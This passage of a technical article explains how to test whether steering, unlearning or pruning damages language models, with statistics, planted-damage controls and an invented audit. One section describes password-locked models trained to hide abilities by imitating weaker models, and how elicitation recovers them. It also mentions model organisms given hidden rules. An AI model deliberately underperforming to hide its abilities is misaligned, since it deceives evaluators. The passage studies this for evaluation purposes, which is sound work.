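When A is small, the ratio is mostly noise. On a test of 1,000 questions, 20% of which flip between the two models, R has a standard error of about 1.4 points. In the first case, the 95% range for R is 0.2 to 5.8, so even if A is exact, the hidden share could be anywhere from 52% to 98%. In the second case, the same error gives a range of about −90% to 190%, too wide to be useful. Evaluators should report A and R with their margins of error, and add the ratio only when A is many times its own standard error.

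If A is zero, the ratio is undefined, but R can still reveal damage. In the third case, the ordinary scores are equal, but elicitation raises the original model's score by 12 points and the modified model's by only 6. When R is larger than A, the hidden share is negative, meaning the ordinary scores understated the damage.

A ceiling effect makes lost abilities look hidden. If the original model and the modified one both solve nearly every question after elicitation, the test can't show a real difference between them. Pass@k with a large k often causes this. Harder questions or a smaller k can fix it, chosen so that the original model stays well below 100%.

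### Eliciting or teaching

The hardest problem is that fine-tuning may reteach a lost ability. If safety training had erased a model's algebra and 500 worked solutions taught it again, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the ability had only been hidden. Zheng and colleagues could rule this out because they tested isolated facts that the training questions didn't contain. Separate test questions don't solve the problem for algebra, because practice on some equations helps with others.

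Wang and Heckel compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 percentage points, but the gap almost vanished after every model had the same extra training. Wang and Heckel conclude that the base model already had largely similar reasoning ability but was unfamiliar with the task. They also showed that models did equally well on questions left out of the training, which rules out memorised answers, but the training may still have taught the base model to reason better. The models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept their lead even after the extra training.

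Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can start from the same score, and that accuracy can rise with training in both cases. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from the training examples:

excess = Σ (loss on each example before training on it − final loss on new examples)

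Suppose the loss on new examples ends 2.5 nats lower than it started. If it drops all at once after 4 of 50 examples, the excess is 4 × 2.5 = 10 nats. If it falls steadily over all 50, the excess is about 50 × 1.25 = 62.5 nats. A small excess with a large improvement suggests that the ability was already there. The paper supports the measure with proofs and toy models but offers no threshold. It also warns that learning the answer format causes a quick early drop too.

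A simpler control is to give the same training to a model that never had the ability, ideally one of similar size. If that model improves as much as the modified model, the training is probably teaching the ability rather than uncovering a hidden one. The evaluator can also train the modified model on a few examples, then on more, and see whether it recovers almost at once or improves slowly.

### Models with abilities known to be hidden

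In most tests, nobody knows how much ability there is to find. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Because the score with the password showed what the model could do, the researchers could measure how much of the hidden ability they recovered without it. They hid five abilities: writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering MMLU questions, explaining mistakes in code, and applying a series of simple made-up functions.

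Fine-tuning needed surprisingly few good demonstrations to recover hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, one was often enough to recover most of it, and 512 were not much better than 4. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on code could unlock mathematics, so an evaluator may not need examples of every damaged skill.

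The failed attempts at elicitation are as useful as the successful ones. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, left performance below the known level, no matter how many the researchers used. Performance at explaining code mistakes also stayed well below the known level when the demonstrations were reference answers that the model couldn't imitate closely, but came very close to it when they were in a style the model could produce. Training on a subject that wasn't locked did little to unlock the locked ones.

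To elicit abilities without demonstrations, the researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. This recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code, but it needed thousands of scored answers and failed when the model almost never produced a right answer to reward. That is why a model that imitated the very weak Pythia-1B recovered poorly on mathematics. An evaluator who relied on this method alone would have mistaken a hidden ability for a lost one.

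These models were probably easier to unlock than a model damaged by a safety intervention. Their hidden skill was intact by design, and the researchers had just trained them to use it. Small models that learned the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it in later fine-tuning. A password is also a cleaner switch than the mixture of shared shifts and real erosion that Palit and colleagues found. So a skill that a few demonstrations don't restore after unlearning could still be hidden.

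### What the extra effort buys

Accuracy, perplexity and embedding similarity can look equally bad whether an ability is lost or could be restored with a few examples. Xu, Yue and colleagues saw accuracy collapse both in models that brief training could restore and in models that it couldn't. Elicitation separates such cases, and it can also reveal a drop in a model's best performance that an ordinary score misses.

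Elicitation takes much more compute than measuring perplexity, which needs only one pass over a fixed text. Sampling 16 answers to each of 1,000 questions from two models means generating 32,000 answers instead of 2,000. Fine-tuning adds at least two training runs, and more if the evaluator repeats them with different data to check that the result is stable. Elicitation also covers only the abilities that someone chose to test, so the evaluator first needs a graded set of questions or a search for changed answers.

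The evaluator can save effort by trying instructions and examples first, and fine-tuning only if a meaningful gap remains. If better instructions close the gap, the developer may be able to fix the problem with a new system prompt. If only fine-tuning closes it, the model needs repair before release, because it will still perform at the level that scored 50 when users ask ordinary questions.

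## Checking the metrics on known damage, and a worked audit

Before relying on a metric, an evaluator can check what it detects. They can damage some copies of the original model by known amounts, leave other copies undamaged, and measure how well the metric separates the two groups.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, used this kind of design to test twelve metrics of forgetting. They trained 60 copies of a small Llama model on TOFU's invented authors. Thirty learned the facts in the forget set and thirty did not. They varied the training text so that a metric couldn't separate the two groups by phrasing alone. Some copies learned the facts from paraphrased answers or biographies, while some copies without the knowledge were trained on celebrity biographies or on wrong answers to the same questions. Each group had one copy for every combination of three kinds of text,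 five learning rates and two stages of training.

They then computed each metric's AUC for separating the two groups. ROUGE, the word-overlap score, had an AUC of 0.79, so the copy without the knowledge scored higher in about one pair in five. Truth Ratio, which compares the probabilities of a correct answer and a similar wrong one, had an AUC of 0.95.

These values depend on the models and data as well as on the metric. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) used groups of the same size and reported 0.722 for ROUGE. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.870 for a version of ROUGE on models that also process images. With 30 copies in each group, an AUC of 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.722 could be due to chance.

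Dorna and colleagues used one measure of general capability, a combination of nine scores on retained authors, real authors and world facts, to exclude models from a later experiment if they had lost more than 20% of their utility. They did not test how well this or any other measure of general capability detects a known loss.

That gap matters because a broken model can look like a successfully unlearned one. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the model unlearned by gradient ascent scored highest on robustness, which includes resistance to attempts to recover the deleted knowledge. But its utility had fallen from 0.421 to 0.066, and the researchers suspect it was resistant partly because it could hardly answer anything.

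### Planting damage of known size

Random noise in the weights is the easiest kind of damage to grade. A program multiplies every weight w by a slightly different random factor:

w′ = w · (1 + σε)

Here ε comes from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the dose. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses this kind of noise because the damage grows gradually with the dose, whereas setting activations to zero tends to make a model fail completely.

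The damage may still grow much faster than the noise. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) added noise to the weights of OLMo3-7B in proportion to their typical size. Noise of 10% lowered a pooled benchmark score from 0.498 to 0.459, and noise of 20% lowered it to 0.292, a loss about five times as large. An evaluator interested in subtle damage therefore needs to test several low noise levels.

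That experiment tested a probe that predicts benchmark scores using little compute. The probe predicted losses of 0.012 and 0.060 when the real ones were 0.039 and 0.205. It ranked the copies correctly but underestimated both losses by about 70%. When the probe predicts a small loss, the real loss may therefore be much larger.

Removing whole layers causes larger and more uneven damage. According to *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing a single layer from Qwen3-8B could lower GSM8K accuracy by more than 50 points. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from three models. Some removals had little effect, while others sharply lowered math and programming scores.

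Copies like these can reveal damage that a fluency check misses. In Qwen and Llama, text stayed largely fluent near the sharp drops in mathematics and programming, so counting repeated phrases would have missed the damage. In Mistral, removing layer 24 greatly increased repetition without lowering the test scores, because the model gave a valid answer and then rambled.

A damaged copy that someone has partly repaired is also useful. After Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers and briefly retrained the model, it kept nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tests that required written answers. They also found that pruning cut a Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.3% to 0.9%, and that training all of the pruned model's weights on the original model's solutions restored it to no more than 51.5%. A set of metrics that rates such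 a copy as nearly undamaged relies too heavily on multiple-choice questions.

An evaluator can also remove smaller parts. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed attention heads or neurons from GPT-2, a small older model. They then tested it on unfinished sentences about two people. For example, the next word in "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to" should be "Mary". The table shows how often the model preferred the right name to the wrong one.

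| Version | Perplexity | Right name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5 | 94.8% |
| 30% of neurons removed by weight size | 74.6 | 17.7% |
| 30% of heads removed at random | 140.1 | 36.4% |
| 70% of neurons removed by weight size | 18,934 | 42.2% |

The second version looks less damaged than the third when judged by perplexity, but it chooses the wrong name far more often. Across all twelve damaged versions, the rank correlation between higher perplexity and lower accuracy is only about 0.06, whereas perplexity and benchmark scores were strongly correlated after model editing.

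The results also show why a larger dose doesn't always lower a score further. Guessing scores 50% on this task. When the model scored 17.7%, it systematically preferred the wrong name, but when it scored 42.2%, it had lost so much ability that it was closer to guessing. The evaluator therefore has to measure the harm at each dose.

To lower one skill, the evaluator can fine-tune a copy on wrong solutions, for instance incorrect arithmetic. This may damage other skills as well. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule in yes-or-no decisions. On average, the models kept only 85.7% of the original's MT-Bench score. To limit such side effects, Wang and colleagues blend the trained weights with the original ones:

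W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

The same formula can produce different amounts of damage. At q = 0 the copy is the original model, and at q = 1 it has the full effect of the training. Values in between usually give a weaker effect, though not necessarily in proportion to q.

### Controls and detection limits

The simplest undamaged controls are repeated runs of the original model. Kübler and colleagues reran it in four ways: with no changes, with different serving software, on one processor instead of eight, and on a different type of processor. Their statistical tests flagged none of these runs.

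They also found that software problems can look like capability damage. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original, but a spot check in other software showed a much smaller loss. They attributed most of the drop to a bug in the serving program. An evaluator who sees scores collapse should repeat part of the test in different software before blaming the intervention.

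Reruns alone are a poor control for perplexity because their perplexities on a fixed text barely differ, so almost any intervention would look like damage. The controls should also include copies that differ from the original model in style but not in ability, such as copies briefly fine-tuned on reworded versions of its correct answers. The evaluator has to confirm with large tests that these copies are undamaged.

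For embedding similarity, the equivalent control is a harmless paraphrase, which ROSCOE's comparison with reference solutions lacked. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) included one in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, where they asked language models to rewrite texts at six levels of damage, from a paraphrase (level 0) to severe inventions (level 5). A good metric should score the paraphrases highest and the severe inventions lowest.

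Suppose an evaluator has 20 controls and 20 damaged copies that have each lost about 4 points on a large arithmetic test. If the damaged copy has higher perplexity in 248 of the 400 pairs, perplexity has an AUC of 0.62. If the damaged copy scores lower on a sample of GSM8K problems in 380 pairs, the sample has an AUC of 0.95. The arithmetic test and the sample must use different questions, or the same lucky and unlucky answers would affect both scores and make the sample look better at detecting damage than it is.

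The evaluator also needs a threshold for flagging a model as damaged. One option is to flag a model only if it scores worse than all 20 controls, which gives a new undamaged model of the same kind about a 1 in 21 chance of a false alarm. The evaluator then counts how many damaged copies the metric flags at each dose. The metric's detection limit is the smallest dose at which it flags 80% of them.

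When there are too few copies for this, the evaluator can divide the average fall in a score by the spread of that score among the controls. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses a similar ratio to choose benchmarks for developing models. The ratio compares how well a benchmark separates better models from worse ones with how much its scores vary between training steps. Benchmarks with a higher ratio gave more reliable decisions in small experiments.

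Planted damage may differ from the damage a safety intervention causes. Eigler and colleagues checked whether ranking metrics by their artificial errors gave the same order as ranking them by human ratings. The correlation between the two rankings exceeded 0.9 in several question-answering tests but was only 0.28 to 0.49 for English-to-Czech translation. Weight noise spreads damage at random across the whole model, while a steering vector pushes the activations at every token in the same direction, and unlearning often does the most harm to topics close to the one being unlearned.

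When checking a metric on known damage, it helps to include damage caused by the intervention's own mechanism. A developer can raise the steering strength, or continue unlearning, until thorough tests find a clear loss, then work back towards milder settings. If evaluators plant several kinds of damage, they should report the detection limit for each, because an average could hide the kind that the metric misses.

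### A worked audit

In this invented example, a company steers a chat model to make it less sycophantic and wants to know whether this damaged its other abilities. It compares the original and steered models on the same prompts, with the same settings. In the table, a lost answer is one that only the original model gets right, and a gained answer is one that only the steered model gets right.

| Test | Result | Change |
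|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on a fixed text | 7.10 before, 7.18 after | +0.011 nats per token |
| Embedding similarity | 0.92 between two original runs, 0.91 between original and steered | −0.01 |
| MMLU, 2,000 questions | 110 lost, 104 gained | −0.3 points |
| GSM8K, 1,319 questions | 92 lost, 40 gained | −3.9 points |
| Blinded judge, 300 untied pairs | 168 for the original, 132 for the steered model | 56% for the original |
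| GSM8K after equal elicitation | 71 lost, 60 gained | −0.8 points |

The perplexity result makes a general collapse of language modelling unlikely, but the company can't tell from it whether the rise of 0.011 nats comes from a harmless change of style or a serious loss on a few tokens.

If the company measured similarity on 400 prompts and the per-prompt differences had a standard deviation of 0.10, the drop of 0.01 is two standard errors, so the answers have probably changed slightly. The score doesn't show whether they got better or worse, and a few wrong digits would hardly affect it.

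On MMLU, the loss is 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.73, which is not significant by McNemar's test (p is about 0.37). The upper 95% bound on the loss is 1.5 points, so the model would pass if the company had set a margin of 2 points in advance, but not a margin of 1 point. Allowing for guessing, a 1.5-point drop could mean the model no longer knows the answers to 2% of the questions.

The GSM8K result is much clearer. The 52 extra losses are about 4.5 standard deviations more than we would expect from an undamaged model. An undamaged model would lose this many by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. The 95% range for the drop is 2.2 to 5.6 points. Performance on these problems has fallen, even though the first three metrics hardly changed.

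The company then reads the 92 lost answers. Suppose it finds five refusals and four solutions cut off by the length limit. Without those nine, there are 83 losses and 40 gains, still a drop of 3.3 points, so refusals and truncation explain little of the fall. The other 83 are complete solutions with wrong results, and many skip a step that the original model wrote out.

The judge's preference for the original is about 2.1 standard deviations from an even split (one-sided p = 0.02), with a 95% range of 50.4% to 61.6%. If the company counts MMLU, GSM8K and the judge as three tests, this is the second-smallest p-value, which Holm's method requires to be below 0.025, so the result only just passes. The judge may also be reacting to style, so the company should check whether length affects its choices and test it on planted errors.

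In the last test, both models get the same worked examples and are asked to write out every step, with the steering vector still on. The gap on GSM8K shrinks from 3.9 to 0.8 points, so about 80% of the apparent loss was ability the model still had. The remaining gap has a standard error of about 0.9 points and an upper bound of 2.3, which leaves open whether any loss is permanent. The company also has to repeat its sycophancy test with these prompts, because the examples might have offset the steering. Suppose they didn't.

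The company could then publish this claim:

> At the steering strength tested, the steered model scored 3.9 percentage points lower than the original on GSM8K (95% range 2.2 to 5.6). When the prompt included worked examples and asked for written steps, the difference was 0.8 points, with an upper bound of 2.3. There was no significant difference on 2,000 MMLU questions, but the data do not exclude a loss of up to 1.5 points. A blinded language-model judge slightly preferred the original model's answers. The tests did not cover programming, long conversations, agentic tasks or languages other than English.

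If the company had stopped after MMLU, it could truthfully have reported a 1% rise in perplexity, nearly unchanged similarity and no significant loss of accuracy. Many readers would have concluded that steering had done no harm.

Users who ask ordinary questions would still face the 3.9-point loss, so the company could lower the steering strength or use the system prompt to ask for written steps. After either change, it would need to retest safety and mathematics, preferably on new problems, because it has now used GSM8K to choose the remedy.

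### Reading a claim of no capability loss

*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) tested GPT-2 with noise added to the numerical representation of its prompts, using 100 examples from each of four datasets and three random samples of noise. It concluded that the results "support preservation of benchmark utility on the sampled examples", a claim that is easy to read too much into.

The undisturbed model scored 25% on HellaSwag, which is what guessing gets on a four-option test, so the score had almost no room to drop. Even a better benchmark, with 100 questions and a flip rate of 10%, could reliably detect only losses of about 8 points or more. Averaging three samples of noise helps somewhat, but the test still has only 100 questions. The conclusion applies only to the examples tested.

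These questions help to judge such claims:

1. Did the researchers run both models themselves, with the same prompts, settings and software? A published score for the original model is not enough.
2. Did the intervention achieve its purpose at the setting they tested for damage? A vector too weak to change behaviour will usually do no harm either.
3. If they report perplexity, which text did they use and which model predicted it?
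4. Was the original model's score well above guessing and well below 100%?
5. Did any test require a long solution that a program could check?
6. Did the tests include the subjects nearest to the intervention's target, and harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones?
7. How many questions were there, and how many answers changed in each direction? If the paper doesn't give the changes, a flip rate of 10% allows a rough estimate of the smallest loss the test could find.
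8. Did the researchers set an acceptable loss in advance, and is the upper bound below it?
9. Does the paper report every test separately, and does it count refusals, unfinished answers and answers without a score?
10. Did the researchers choose the best setting on the same questions that they used for the final result?
11. Is there evidence that the metric or judge can detect damage of the relevant kind and size?

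A paper that does badly on this list may still describe a harmless intervention, but it doesn't contain enough evidence for a reader to rely on that claim.

### A cheap, a middling and a thorough set

The table gives three sets of tests for a small or medium-sized model. A stronger model needs a harder mathematics test than GSM8K. The detectable losses are based on an assumed flip rate of 10%.

| Set | Tests | What it can miss |
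|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Perplexity on prose, code and worked calculations; a count of repeated phrases; 200 GSM8K problems; 50 pairs of answers read by a person | Losses below about 6 points in mathematics; most losses of knowledge; damage near an unlearned topic |
| Middling | The cheap set, plus all of GSM8K, at least 2,000 MMLU questions, IFEval, XSTest, a blinded judge and, for unlearning, questions graded by distance from the topic | Losses below about 2 points; damage in long tasks, long conversations or other languages; whether a lost ability is only hidden |
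| Thorough | The middling set, plus programming and agentic tasks, other languages, expert raters, several strengths or training runs, elicitation of both models, and trials of the metrics on planted damage | Rare failures; abilities that nobody chose to test; losses too small for the number of questions |

The low-compute set works for comparing dozens of steering strengths or unlearning checkpoints, because it can quickly eliminate the ones that break the model. If a setting passes, the developer still has to run the medium-compute set before drawing any conclusions about general ability. In the invented audit, a test of 200 GSM8K problems would have detected the 3.9-point loss only about half the time.

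The middling set is a reasonable minimum for a paper that introduces a safety method. A developer about to change a widely used model has more reason to run the thorough set, and can start by testing the abilities its users need most.

Even the thorough set can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one request in 1,000 at random, there is a 37% chance that it won't occur in 1,000 tests. The developer should therefore keep the original model available after release so that the two models can be compared on real requests.
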